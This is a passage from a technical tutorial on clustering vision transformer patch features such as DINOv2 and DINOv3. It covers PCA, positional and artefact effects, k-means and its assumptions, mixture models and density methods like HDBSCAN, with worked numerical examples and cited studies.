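Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and describes each vector by its scores along them. Keeping every component rotates the data and leaves distances between centred vectors unchanged. Dropping the components with the least variation can only shrink distances, and may merge groups that differ along the dropped directions. Ryo reduced DINOv3's feature vectors from 768 numbers to 16 before running k-means, choosing 16 as a fixed setting rather than by how much variation it kept.

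Some analysts also whiten the scores, dividing each by its standard deviation. Suppose two patches differ by 10 along a component with a standard deviation of 20, and by 2 along one with a standard deviation of 1. The first component contributes 100 of the 104 units of squared distance before whitening, but only 0.25 of 4.25 after. Ryo did not whiten the scores, so weak and possibly noisy components did not count as much as strong ones.

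PCA keeps the components that vary most, which are not always the most meaningful. Pawlowsky and colleagues warn that it may drop a useful feature that varies little, and that this can affect the clusters if PCA comes before k-means. PCA can also keep an unwanted pattern that varies a lot, such as a patch's location.

### Clusters of image location

Vision transformers need information about each patch's position, and this information can remain in the vectors that an analyst clusters. Pawlowsky and colleagues measured it by fitting a linear model that predicts a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its vector. They fitted the model on about 2.5% of the patches in an image and tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average position. They mainly used microscope images of materials that look much the same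 throughout, because in ordinary photographs a patch's content can indicate its position (sky, for example, is usually at the top).

| Model | R², microscope images | R², texture photographs | R², random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small plus | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| CLIP, base | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

R² measures how well location can be read from a vector, but not how much location adds to the distance between vectors. Location could be perfectly readable from a direction along which the vectors hardly vary, and so add little to the distance. The clusters are more direct evidence that location matters. On an image of a steel alloy, k-means on DINOv2's vectors split an almost uniform surface by position. Pawlowsky and colleagues picked such examples to show the problem, and found little difference between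 models on ordinary photographs.

Clusters based on position typically appear as bands, rings or halves in the same place in unrelated images. An analyst can test for them by mirroring the image, since clusters based on content should move with it.

Using features from an earlier layer can reduce the position effect. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a paper on automating electron microscopes, compares five layers of DINOv3 and reports a stronger position effect in the later ones. Pawlowsky and colleagues saw the same trend and attribute it to DINOv3 adding position information at every layer, whereas DINOv2 adds it once at the start. Cuttano and colleagues suspect Gram anchoring instead. Neither group retrained DINOv3 without its suspected cause, so neither explanation is confirmed.

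Cuttano and colleagues use a projection to remove location from the feature vectors. They pass an image of random noise through DINOv3, and since noise has no objects, the main directions in the resulting vectors mostly reflect location. For each such unit-length direction b, they replace every feature vector v with v − (v·b)b, which removes the part of v along b. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses the same projection and normalises the vectors to a fixed length before and after it. For DINOv2, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes estimating the location component by averaging the vectors at each position over a million images, so that the image content largely cancels out.

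The projection improved matching between images. For each marked point in one image, Cuttano and colleagues looked for the most similar patch in another. With the base-size DINOv3, the share of matches within the loosest tolerance of the correct point rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. They kept the original vectors for clustering within an image, however, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object and location helps to group them. Removing location therefore makes most sense for concepts pooled across images, and for uniform surfaces where position is irrelevant.

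### Artefact tokens and registers

Some patch vectors are far longer than the rest and contain little information about their own patch. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the original finding, which came from the largest DINOv2 model, where researchers counted any vector longer than 150 as an outlier. These vectors were worse than normal ones for predicting a patch's position or reconstructing its pixels, but better for classifying the whole image. The model appears to reuse patches with redundant content, such as plain background, to store information about the whole scene.

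Outliers can have a large effect on k-means because it squares distances. Two vectors of length 50 at right angles have a squared distance of 5,000. If one of them has length 200 instead, the squared distance is 42,500, so a few outliers can pull a centroid away from ordinary patches or form a cluster of their own. Length normalisation reduces this effect but doesn't restore the local content that the outliers lack.

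Artefacts usually show up as a cluster of isolated patches scattered over sky or walls, and a map of vector lengths will show whether these patches are outliers. An attention map, which shows how strongly tokens draw on one another, is not a reliable substitute. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reports a prominent artefact in the attention map of the large DINOv2 model that did not match an unusually long vector.

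Register tokens give the model somewhere else to store this information. Siméoni and colleagues saw outliers in the sky and other plain areas when they trained their largest model without registers, so they added registers to fix this. For models that lack registers, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a fix that requires no retraining. It links the outliers in the large DINOv2 model to fewer than 25 neurons and moves those neurons' activity into an added token. If a version of the model with registers exists, using it is simpler.

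### Evidence far from the token

A patch's vector can have a normal length and still depend mostly on another part of the image. The patch's receptive field is the area that could influence its vector, which in a transformer is the whole image. Its effective receptive field is the part of that area that actually influences the vector. Kim and colleagues estimate the effective receptive field separately for each image, as a map of how much each pixel contributed to the vector.

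In convolutional networks, the method works through the layers and divides each vector among the earlier vectors that produced it. Each source's share is the dot product of its contribution with the new vector, divided by the new vector's squared length. If the contributions (3, 0) and (0, 4) add up to (3, 4), the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The new vector's pixel map is then 0.36 times the first source's map plus 0.64 times the second's. For transformers, a different method traces contributions back through the attention layers.

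They applied this to features that sparse autoencoders had found in a CLIP transformer. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on an irrelevant background patch, but its effective receptive field covered spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another feature responded to groups of three. Its most active patches seemed arbitrary, but its effective receptive field covered three round objects in one image and two dogs and a person in another. Such mismatches between the most active patch and the effective receptive field were rare in early layers, where they mostly involved the class token, and more common in later ones.

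To test the maps, Kim and colleagues started with a blank image, added patches in order of score and recorded how quickly the feature became active again. Its activity generally recovered faster than when they added the most active patches first. However, a mostly blank image is unlike the model's usual inputs, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that the maps prove cause and effect.

Two patches can have similar vectors because their scenes are similar, even if the patches show different things. This may be happening when a cluster's highlighted patches have nothing obvious in common but the full images share a theme. Naming such a cluster from the highlighted patches alone could give it the wrong label. To check, the analyst can cover the patch, then instead cover the part of the scene suspected of causing the similarity, and see which change moves the vector more.

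## Running k-means and knowing what it assumes

K-means sorts a pool of feature vectors into k clusters and represents each cluster by its centroid, the mean of its vectors. Its cost, the total squared distance that it tries to minimise, is

φ = Σₓ minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖²

Here x runs over all the vectors and cⱼ is the centroid of cluster j. For the one-number vectors 11, 12 and 13 with a centroid at 12, the sum of squared distances is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

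Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*, note that minimizing the k-means objective is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every dataset. Most analysts instead use Lloyd's algorithm, which is so common that people usually just call it k-means.

### Lloyd's algorithm

Lloyd's algorithm starts from k centres, often k vectors picked at random from the pool, and alternates the same two steps as SLIC, assigning each vector to its nearest centre and then moving each centre to the mean of its vectors. It stops when the assignments no longer change. Neither step can raise the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, because the first gives every vector the smallest distance available and the second moves each centre to the point where its cluster's total is lowest. For any other point z, the cluster's total is higher by the number of vectors times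 the squared distance from z to the mean. For example, the total for 11, 12 and 13 is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 when measured from their mean, 12, and 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 when measured from 11, which is 2 plus 3 × 1². Since the total keeps falling and there are only finitely many ways to sort the vectors into k clusters, the algorithm has to stop.

A cluster can lose all its vectors while k-means runs, leaving it without a mean. *Fair Coresets and Streaming Algorithms for Fair k-Means Clustering* (2018) describes the usual fix, picking a new centre at random.

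The stopping point is only a local optimum. Neither step can improve it, but a different grouping might have a much smaller total squared distance from points to their centres. For example, suppose k = 2 and the four points are the corners of a wide rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1). The best grouping pairs the two points on the left and the two on the right, for a total of 1. But if the starting centres are (0, 0) and (0, 1), the first step pairs the two bottom points and the two top points. The centres move to (5, 0) and (5, 1), every point is already with its nearest centre, and the algorithm stops with a total of 100. Widening the rectangle can make this result arbitrarily bad.

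### Seeding and restarts

K-means++ chooses starting centres, or seeds, that are spread out. Arthur and Vassilvitskii pick the first centre at random from the data, then pick each further centre with probability proportional to D², its squared distance from the nearest centre so far. If the first centre in the rectangle is (0, 0), the other three points have D² values of 1, 100 and 101. The bad second seed, (0, 1), has a probability of 1/202, or 0.5%, compared with 33% if all three points were equally likely.

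Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved a loose guarantee for these seeds: the expected sum of squared distances to the nearest center is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the minimum. *Breathing K-Means* (2020) calculates that this factor is 52.84 for k = 100, but adds that running Lloyd's algorithm from the seeds usually lowers the sum a lot.

The experimental results for k-means++ are more encouraging. One test ran each method 20 times with k = 25 on 10,000 points in 25 well-separated round groups. The k-means objective, where lower is better, averaged 48,050 with random seeds and 15.8 with k-means++. The best random run reached 25,735. If the groups are equally large, 25 random seeds land in 25 different groups only about once in 5.7 billion attempts. Otherwise some group gets at least two seeds and another gets none, and Lloyd's algorithm can rarely move a centre across the gap. On measurements of clouds,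 which don't form such clear groups, k-means++ lowered the average objective by 19% to 43%, depending on k.

Because the starting centres are chosen at random, a single run can still end in a poor clustering. The analyst therefore runs k-means several times with different random seeds and keeps the run with the smallest total squared distance from points to their centres. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also reduces the risk within each run by drawing several candidates for each new centre and keeping the one that lowers this total most. *Improved seeding strategies for k-means and k-GMM* (2025) gives the number of candidates as 2 + log k, or about seven for k = 200. The paper reports that this greedy version beats several more elaborate methods in practice, although its worst-case guarantee is weaker than that of plain k-means++.

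K-means++ favours distant vectors as seeds even if they are artefacts, which is a weakness when clustering vision transformer features. The unusually long token in the earlier example would be 8.5 times as likely as an ordinary vector to become the next seed. Restarts don't help, since the run with the lowest squared error may well be one that gives the artefacts their own centroid.

### The Gaussian mixture behind the cost

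The cost function favours some kinds of cluster over others, and a statistical model shows which. In a Gaussian mixture, each vector comes from one of k bell-shaped clouds. Suppose that all the clouds are equally common and have the same variance σ² in every direction, which statisticians call equal spherical covariances. The probability that a vector x came from cloud j is then

rⱼ = exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖² / 2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−‖x − cₗ‖² / 2σ²)

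These probabilities are soft memberships that add up to 1. Take a vector with squared distances of 4 and 6 from two centres. Its membership in the nearer cloud is 73% when σ² = 1, 98% when σ² = 0.25, and over 99.9999% when σ² = 0.05. As σ² shrinks towards zero, the nearest centre gets all the membership, which is hard assignment. The standard way to fit a mixture alternates between computing the memberships and moving each centre to the mean of the vectors, weighted by membership. In this limit, it becomes Lloyd's algorithm.

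*The next-generation K-means algorithm* (2018) reaches the same result without shrinking the variance. It assumes from the start that every vector belongs wholly to one group. For n vectors of m numbers each, twice the negative log-likelihood (a measure of how badly the model fits) is then

mn ln σ² + φ/σ²

up to a constant. The grouping affects only φ, so the most likely grouping is the one with the lowest k-means cost, whatever the variance is.

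K-means will run on any vectors, and it often recovers groups that aren't round if they are far enough apart. But when groups are close together, the borders between them depend on k-means's assumptions.

K-means assumes that clusters are round, because squared distance weighs differences in all directions equally. If the data form two parallel strips, each 20 units long and 4 units apart, separating the strips gives a mean squared distance to the cluster center of 33.3, while cutting both in half across the middle gives only 12.3. With k = 2, k-means therefore mixes the strips. Image features could form strips like these if two walls painted differently each ran gradually from sunlight into shade, and the light changed the feature vectors more than the paint did. *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails* (2016) warns that such failures can happen even when the clusters are obvious to the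 eye.

The borders are also flat. The points at equal distances from centroids a and b satisfy

2x · (b − a) = ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

which describes a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. With two clusters, k-means can't separate a ring of points from a blob inside it. The border also lies exactly halfway between the two centroids, even if one group is compact and the other is spread out.

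Finally, k-means returns k groups whether or not the data contain any. If points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with k = 2 cuts them at 0.5 and lowers the sum of squared distances to the cluster centers by 75%. With k = 4 the reduction is 94%. A large reduction is therefore not, by itself, evidence of clusters. In a photograph, k-means can split a clear sky that fades smoothly from dark to pale blue into several bands with sharp edges, and restarts may reproduce the same bands every time.

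### A varied background and a uniform object

K-means assumes that clusters have similar spread, which causes trouble in ordinary images. For example, a varied group might contain the values −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and a tight group 11, 12 and 13. The varied group has a mean of 0, and its squared distances from that mean sum to 64 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 64 = 160. The tight group has a mean of 12 and a sum of 2, so the total for the true grouping is 162.

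On a line, every k-means solution with k = 2 is a single cut, and there are seven places to put it. Three of them cost more than 250. The other four are:

| Cut between | Left mean | Right mean | Left cost | Right cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 0 | −6 | 8 | 8 | 130 | 138 |
| 0 and 4 | −4 | 9.6 | 32 | 53.2 | **85.2** |
| 4 and 8 | −2 | 11 | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| 8 and 11 (true grouping) | 0 | 12 | 160 | 2 | 162 |

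The split with the smallest sum of squared distances moves 4 and 8 from the varied group to the compact one. Moving 8 lowers the varied group's sum by 80 and raises the compact group's by only 12. Moving 4 as well lowers the first by another 48 and raises the second by 39.2. Points at the edge of a spread-out group add a lot to the total, and k-means can reduce it by assigning them to a compact neighbouring group.

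The value 8 is not unusual for its own group, the varied one. It lies 1.4 standard deviations from that group's mean and 4.9 from the mean of the tight group. K-means still assigns it to the tight group because it compares plain distances, and 8 is closer to 12 than to 0. A mixture model that estimates a separate spread for each group can account for the difference in spread.

Suppose the five varied numbers are patches of a hedge, running from deep shadow to sunlit leaves, and the three tight ones are patches of a white van. K-means returns one cluster of dark hedge and another of van plus bright leaves. Laid over the photograph, the second cluster would look like a van with bits of hedge attached. Its IoU with the van is 3/5, or 0.6, and the ARI of the whole grouping is only 0.14. The vectors do separate the van from the leaves, but k-means put the border in the wrong place, so an analyst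 might wrongly conclude that the model confuses the two. When the object is varied and the background is uniform, k-means can instead assign parts of the object to the background. For example, it could group the plainest patches of a patterned shirt with the plain wall behind it.

Better optimisation makes this result worse. If Lloyd's algorithm starts from the true means, 0 and 12, it moves the hedge patch at 8 into the van's cluster and stops there, with one patch in the wrong cluster and a sum of squared distances of 94. Restarts would find the solution that lowers the sum to 85.2, which has two patches in the wrong cluster. With k = 3, the best grouping is {−8, −4}, {0, 4} and {8, 11, 12, 13}, so the van still shares a cluster with a patch of hedge. With k = 4, the van gets its own cluster, but the hedge is split into three.

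The problem goes away if the groups are farther apart. With the tight group at 21, 22 and 23, the sum of squared distances is still 162 for the true grouping and 229 for the next best. Feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions in which a hedge and a van can differ, so k-means will often separate them. It is most likely to fail when the background varies a lot and some of it resembles the object.

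### Clustering by direction

Even after the vectors are normalised to unit length, k-means centroids are ordinary means, and the mean of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. For example, the mean of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71. A loose cluster therefore has a shorter centroid than a tight one, which can affect which cluster a vector joins. Suppose a unit vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to two centroids, one 0.95 long and the other 0.6. The squared distances are about 0.57 and 0.52, so the vector joins the looser cluster although the directions match equally well.

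Spherical k-means removes this effect by rescaling every centroid to unit length after each update. Each vector then joins the cluster whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to it. The borders between clusters are still flat and halfway between the centroids, but they now pass through the origin.

The soft version is a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions, which are the equivalent of round Gaussian clouds on the surface of a sphere. The probability of a unit vector x under a cluster with direction v is proportional to exp(η x · v), where η (the concentration) sets how tightly vectors gather around that direction. With the same η for every cluster and equal weights, the membership of x in cluster v is

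q_v = exp(η x · v) / Σ_u exp(η x · u)

A patch with cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to three directions has memberships of 73%, 27% and 0.2% when η = 10. When η = 50, the first membership rises to 99.3%. Raising η further leads to spherical k-means, just as shrinking the variance of a Gaussian mixture leads to ordinary k-means. Using the same η for every cluster keeps the assumption that all clusters have a similar spread, so the hedge and the van can cause the same trouble on the sphere.

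### The "visual concepts" of 2017

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used both approaches in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, an early study that looked for object parts inside a convolutional network. They ran images of six kinds of vehicle through VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, and sampled 100 vectors per image from its fourth pooling layer, pool-4, where each vector has 512 numbers. They normalised the vectors to unit length and clustered them with k-means++, leaving the centroids unnormalised. They called each centroid a visual concept. Around 200 concepts per type of vehicle usually worked best, judged by how well they detected labelled parts.

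They chose pool-4 because the patches it responded to were about the size of the parts they had labelled. Clusters from the next pooling layer, pool-5, covered larger areas and looked less consistent. At pool-4, patches in the same cluster tended to look very similar, and together the clusters covered nearly all of each vehicle.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues labelled parts such as wheels, headlights and side windows. For each part, they compared the centroid that detected it best with the best single channel. They scored each detector by average precision, which is 1 when the detector ranks every true location above every false one.

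| Vehicle | Best single channel | Best centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplane | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Bicycle | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Train | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Using the labels to pick the best detector inflates the scores in both columns. But this can't explain why the centroids did better, because there were only about 200 centroids to pick from and 512 channels. The result supports grouping whole vectors instead of reading one channel at a time. The test was also lenient about location, because it counted any detection within 56 pixels of the part's centre, in images whose shorter side was 224 pixels.

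The centroids were weaker detectors than a support vector machine, a standard classifier trained on labels. On a separate set of car landmarks, the best channels averaged 0.38, the best centroids 0.48, and the support vector machine 0.58. Wang and colleagues got similar results with the von Mises-Fisher mixture, so the choice between hard and soft assignment seems to have made little difference here. They built the mixture into the network as an extra layer, with one neuron per concept. Training this layer together with the rest of the network risked collapsing the vectors and concepts into a trivial solution.

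There were about 200 concepts but only 39 labelled parts for cars, so clusters and parts could not match one to one. Most concepts responded to one to four parts, often ones that look alike, such as front and side windows. Others captured background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains, and a few had no obvious meaning. A single part could also have several concepts, each covering a different piece of it.

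In a stricter test that required an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled part, single concepts averaged 31%, but the average rose to 60% when 45 concepts voted on each part's location. The voting method used labels to learn where each concept usually appears relative to the part, so the gain does not come from clustering alone. Still, the gain suggests that one k-means cluster is often a fragment of what a person would call a part.

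### Bisecting k-means

Bisecting k-means builds its clusters by repeated splitting. Steinbach, Karypis and Kumar (2000), in *A Comparison of Document Clustering Techniques*, describe the procedure:

1. Put all the vectors in one cluster.
2. Pick a cluster to split.
3. Run k-means with k = 2 on that cluster several times, and keep the best split.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k clusters.

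They split the largest cluster each time, after finding that other rules gave similar results. For feature vectors, a common alternative is to split the cluster with the highest squared error. The choice could matter more in images, where the largest cluster may be a uniform sky that doesn't need splitting.

On the eight numbers, the first split with the lowest total squared error gives {−8, −4, 0} and {4, 8, 11, 12, 13}. The second cluster is larger, and its best split is {4, 8} and {11, 12, 13}. The tight group therefore gets its own cluster at k = 3, whereas ordinary k-means needed k = 4. The total squared error is 42, compared with a minimum of 30 for three clusters, so the grouping with the higher error is the more useful one here.

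The splits form a tree, which an analyst can read at several levels. A cluster of wheels near the top, for example, might divide into car wheels and bicycle wheels lower down. Going from 100 clusters to 101 splits one cluster and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a new run of ordinary k-means can change all of them. The tree can also save a lot of computation. With 4,096 clusters, ordinary k-means compares each vector with 4,096 centres on every pass. A tree with even splits has 12 levels and compares each vector with two centres at each level, so one pass at every level takes 24 comparisons per vector.

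But later splits can't correct early mistakes in the tree. In the example, 4 and 8 ended up on the same branch as the tight group, permanently separated from −8, −4 and 0. Someone reading the tree would conclude that bright leaves are more closely related to the van than to the rest of the hedge. Running ordinary k-means from the final centroids lets vectors move between branches, but the resulting clusters may no longer fit the tree.

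Steinbach and colleagues compared bisecting k-means with a method that builds its tree from the bottom up by merging similar items. Bisecting k-means did better on seven of eight document collections and beat ordinary k-means in most cases. They argue that this is because a document's nearest neighbour is often about a different topic, so early merges go wrong, while k-means relies on averages over whole clusters. The same may hold for image patches, but these results come from word counts and don't establish it.

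Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) chose bisecting k-means for image features in *Decompose the model* because they expected background vectors to be densely packed and important details, such as a bird's beak, to be more spread out. Repeated splitting can give each area its own clusters, but every split still uses k-means, which assumes that clusters have similar spread, as the first cut in the example shows. Their later paper presents its picture of dense and sparse areas as an illustration, not a measurement, and justifies bisecting k-means by how accurately weighted mixtures of centroids reconstruct the vectors.

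In that later paper, Kim and colleagues set the number of clusters to eight times the number of channels in the layer. The last stage of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so 50,000 vectors are divided among 16,384 clusters, or about three per cluster. One unusual vector can move the centroid of such a small cluster a long way. The researchers interpret each centroid by looking at its ten nearest vectors. If those come from the same 50,000, most will usually belong to other clusters. They may still look alike, but they show what is near the centroid more than what is in the cluster.

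## Choosing another method when clusters are not round

K-means put two hedge patches in the van's cluster because it assumes that all clusters have a similar spread. Other methods drop this assumption. Mixture models estimate each cluster's spread, density methods group vectors in crowded areas of any shape, graph methods cut weak links between vectors, and subspace methods find flat planes. They all make other assumptions, and most take more computation than k-means.

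### Mixture models

The Gaussian mixture behind k-means gives every cloud the same weight and the same round shape. A general Gaussian mixture gives each cloud its own weight (its share of the vectors), its own mean and its own covariance matrix, which describes how wide the cloud is in every direction. Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the mixture by repeating two steps:

1. In the expectation step, compute each vector's membership in every cloud. This is the cloud's weight times its density at that vector, divided by the sum of the same product over all clouds.
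2. In the maximisation step, recompute each cloud's weight, mean and covariance from all the vectors, counting each vector in proportion to its membership.

Neither step of EM can lower the likelihood, which measures how well the mixture fits the vectors. Like Lloyd's algorithm, EM can stop at a local optimum, so it also needs restarts.

Separate variances solve the problem with the hedge and the van. The classification log-likelihood scores a hard grouping under a mixture, and higher is better. For n single numbers sorted into groups of size nⱼ with variance σⱼ², it is, with constants dropped,

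Σⱼ nⱼ (ln(nⱼ/n) − ½ ln σⱼ²)

The true grouping scores −13.35, with variances of 32 for the hedge and 0.67 for the van. The k-means grouping scores lower, at −14.75, with variances of 10.7 and 10.6. The true grouping also scores higher than every other cut that leaves at least two numbers on each side. With the true groups' means and variances, the hedge patch at 8 has over 99.99% membership in the hedge, although it is closer to the van's mean.

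Covariance also lets clusters be longer in one direction than another. Suppose the two parallel strips from the k-means example, each 20 units long and 4 apart, each have a variance of 0.25 across their width. When two groups are equally large and have the same shape, a mixture fits better if the variances along and across the strips have a smaller product within each group. This product is 33.3 × 0.25 = 8.3 if the strips are separated and 8.3 × 4.25 = 35.4 if both are cut across the middle, so the mixture separates them.

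This works with a diagonal covariance, which stores one variance per channel, as long as the strips run parallel to a channel's axis. If they run at 45 degrees, each strip has a variance of 16.8 along both axes, for a product of 282. Cutting the strips across the middle gives a product of only 39.6, so the mixture wrongly cuts them there, as k-means does. A full covariance also stores how every pair of channels varies together, so it can describe a strip at any angle.

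### Too many numbers, too few vectors

Fitting a full covariance matrix to each cluster takes far more data than one image provides. *A parallelizable model-based approach for marginal and multivariate clustering* (2022) gives the matrix's size as d(d + 1)/2 parameters per cluster for vectors of length d. With d = 768, that is 295,296 parameters, or 296,064 with the mean. An image with 196 patches has only 196 × 768 = 150,528 values for fitting all the clusters. A diagonal covariance and a mean need only 1,536 parameters per cluster.

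The calculation fails because there are too few vectors. After centring, 196 vectors can vary in at most 195 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 573 others, and the density formula divides by zero. *Regularized EM algorithm* (2023) warns that EM can crash for this reason when there are not many more vectors than dimensions.

The same thing can happen to a single small cloud, even in one dimension. If one cloud is centred exactly on a vector and another covers the remaining vectors, shrinking the first cloud's variance raises the density at that vector, and so the likelihood, without limit. On the eight numbers, a grouping that puts −8 by itself scores higher than the true grouping once the lone cloud's variance falls below about 0.03. The score is −11.6 at a variance of 0.001 and −8.2 at a variance of one millionth. Because the likelihood has no maximum, the best-scoring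 restart may be the least useful one. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites a proof that EM moves towards such a solution extremely fast once it gets close.

Less extreme versions are harder to spot. A cloud can fit two or three nearly identical vectors and give a high likelihood without describing a real group. *Mixture-Models* (2024), which presents a Python library for these methods, recommends limiting how small the covariances can get. *Regularization and Optimization in Model-Based Clustering* (2023) describes another common fix, which is to blend each estimated covariance with a round one. If a cloud has variances of 4 and 0, their average is 2, and a 10% blend gives 3.8 and 0.2, so the cloud stays long but is no longer infinitely thin.

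Reducing the dimensions first also helps, because a cluster's mean and full covariance take only 152 numbers in 16 dimensions. But a flexible cluster shape can't recover structures that the vectors don't separate. Ryo fitted full-covariance mixtures to DINOv3 vectors reduced to 16 dimensions. On whole images, an automatic search that allowed up to 12 clusters selected 12 in all five examples shown, and the regions mostly didn't match visible structures. With vectors from small, enlarged crops, the search selected between 4 and 9.

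Ordinary mixture models also don't account for where patches are in the image. *Deep Gaussian mixture model for unsupervised image segmentation* (2024) describes treating pixels as independent as the main weakness of these models. It replaces the expectation step with updates to a convolutional network, which tends to give neighbouring pixels similar memberships. FlexMM, the clustering model in *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (2026), builds spatial smoothing into the mixture. It clusters network features after reducing them to the components that account for 95% of the variation.

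### Heavy tails for outliers

Gaussian density falls so quickly with distance that a few artefact tokens can drag a cloud's mean towards them or stretch its covariance. A Student-t distribution has heavier tails, so distant vectors are less surprising and have less influence. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) gives its density, which is proportional to

|Σ|^(−1/2) (1 + δ/ν)^(−(ν + d)/2)

Here δ is the squared distance from the centre, measured relative to the cloud's width in each direction, with Σ describing those widths. The distribution has heavy tails when the degrees of freedom, ν, are small, and approaches a Gaussian as ν grows.

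When EM updates the centre of a Student-t cloud, it multiplies each vector's membership by (ν + d)/(ν + δ). If the van's cluster contains 11, 12, 13 and an artefact at 40, the ordinary mean is 19. Starting from a centre of 12 with Σ = 1 and ν = 3, the four weights are 1, 1.33, 1 and 0.005, so the new centre is 12.04. In 768 dimensions, a typical member of a cloud has a δ of about 768 and a weight of about 1. A token four times as far away has 16 times the δ, so its weight is about 0.06.

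Evidence that Student-t mixtures help comes mostly from other kinds of data. *Alternatives to the EM Algorithm for ML-Estimation* (2019) cites work in which they modelled small pixel patches better than Gaussian mixtures. *Bayesian Logistic Shape Model Inference* (2021) uses them to outline the inner ear in CT scans because they are less sensitive to extreme intensities, and *Pro-t-VAE* (2026) uses them to find typical examples among features it learns for the purpose. They seem likely to help with transformer patches that contain artefacts too, but these papers don't test that. Heavy tails also don't prevent a cloud from collapsing onto one vector, so the covariance still needs a lower limit.

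### Mean shift

Density methods define a cluster as an area where vectors are crowded together. Mean shift starts at each vector, averages all the vectors within a fixed radius, moves to that average, and repeats until it stops moving. Vectors that end at the same density peak form a cluster. Like quickshift, mean shift doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but the radius largely determines how many it returns.

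A single radius works badly when groups differ in density. On the eight numbers, a radius of 2 finds the van but puts each hedge patch in its own cluster. A radius of 5 still leaves four hedge patches separate and moves the one at 8 into the van's cluster. Mean shift also compares each vector with all the others at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large pool.

### HDBSCAN and noise

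HDBSCAN considers many density levels instead of one. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues describe the procedure in *Beyond Scalars* (2024), which uses it to find concepts in vision transformers:

1. Find each vector's core distance, the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. This is small in crowded areas.
2. Set the mutual reachability distance between two vectors to the largest of three numbers: their two core distances and the distance between them.
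3. Connect all the vectors in a tree that has the smallest possible total of these distances.
4. Remove the longest links first, so that the tree breaks into smaller and denser groups.
5. Ignore groups below a minimum size, and keep either the groups that survive over a wide range of densities or the smallest groups at the ends of the branches. Label the remaining vectors as noise.

With m = 2, the van patch at 11 has a core distance of 2, because its second-nearest neighbour is at 13. The mutual reachability distance between the patches at 11 and 12 is therefore 2, although they are only 1 apart. The three van patches connect at a distance of 2. The hedge patches from −4 to 8 connect to one another and to the van at 4, and the patch at −8 joins at 8. At any cut-off between 2 and 4, the van is a cluster and all five hedge patches are noise.

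A density method can therefore find the van without mixing in any leaves, but miss the hedge entirely. The noise label is useful for artefacts and for patches that contain two things, but it can also hide a varied concept, so an analyst should inspect the points labelled as noise before discarding them.

HDBSCAN can also produce soft memberships. It represents each cluster by several of its densest vectors, since a single centroid can't describe a curved shape, and measures the distance from a new vector to the nearest of them. If these distances are 1 and 3 for two clusters, inverting them and scaling them to add up to 1 gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25. A separate score measures how early the vector would join each cluster as the density threshold falls. If these scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the method multiplies the square root of each cluster's distance score by the square of its other score.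 This gives 0.554 and 0.020, which scale to 96.5% and 3.5%. It then multiplies both percentages by the estimated probability that the vector isn't noise.

### Density in hundreds of dimensions

Crowded areas are hard to find in high-dimensional data because the distances between points become more alike. If the entries of each vector are independent random numbers with a variance of 1, the distance between two vectors averages 1.8 in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 768 dimensions, the average is 39.2 but the standard deviation is about 1, so a vector's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest one. Real feature vectors have more structure than this, but they still have this problem.

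*Outlier Cluster Formation in Spectral Clustering* (Ina, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2017) tested DBSCAN, a simpler predecessor of HDBSCAN that uses one density threshold, on artificial data with 150 outliers and five clusters of 30 points each. DBSCAN recovered the clusters best in 64 dimensions. Above 256 dimensions it failed completely, even though the researchers searched for its best settings, while a graph method continued to work.

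For this reason, Cuttano and colleagues chose not to use density methods on DINOv3 patches. They also rejected k-means because it needs the number of clusters in advance. Instead, they used agglomerative clustering, which merges similar patches from the bottom up. This suits DINOv3, whose patch vectors are uniform within an object, but a wrong merge early on cannot be undone.

Most other analysts reduce the dimensions first, often with UMAP or t-SNE, which try to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The choice between them can change the result a lot. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) clustered whole images of 30 bird species. Using DINOv3 features, HDBSCAN found an average of 33 clusters after t-SNE and 47 after UMAP, so the number of clusters may reflect the reduction method rather than the model. The clustering algorithm also affected the count.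 With DINOv2 features and t-SNE, HDBSCAN found 34 clusters and DBSCAN found 221.

### HDBSCAN on vision transformers

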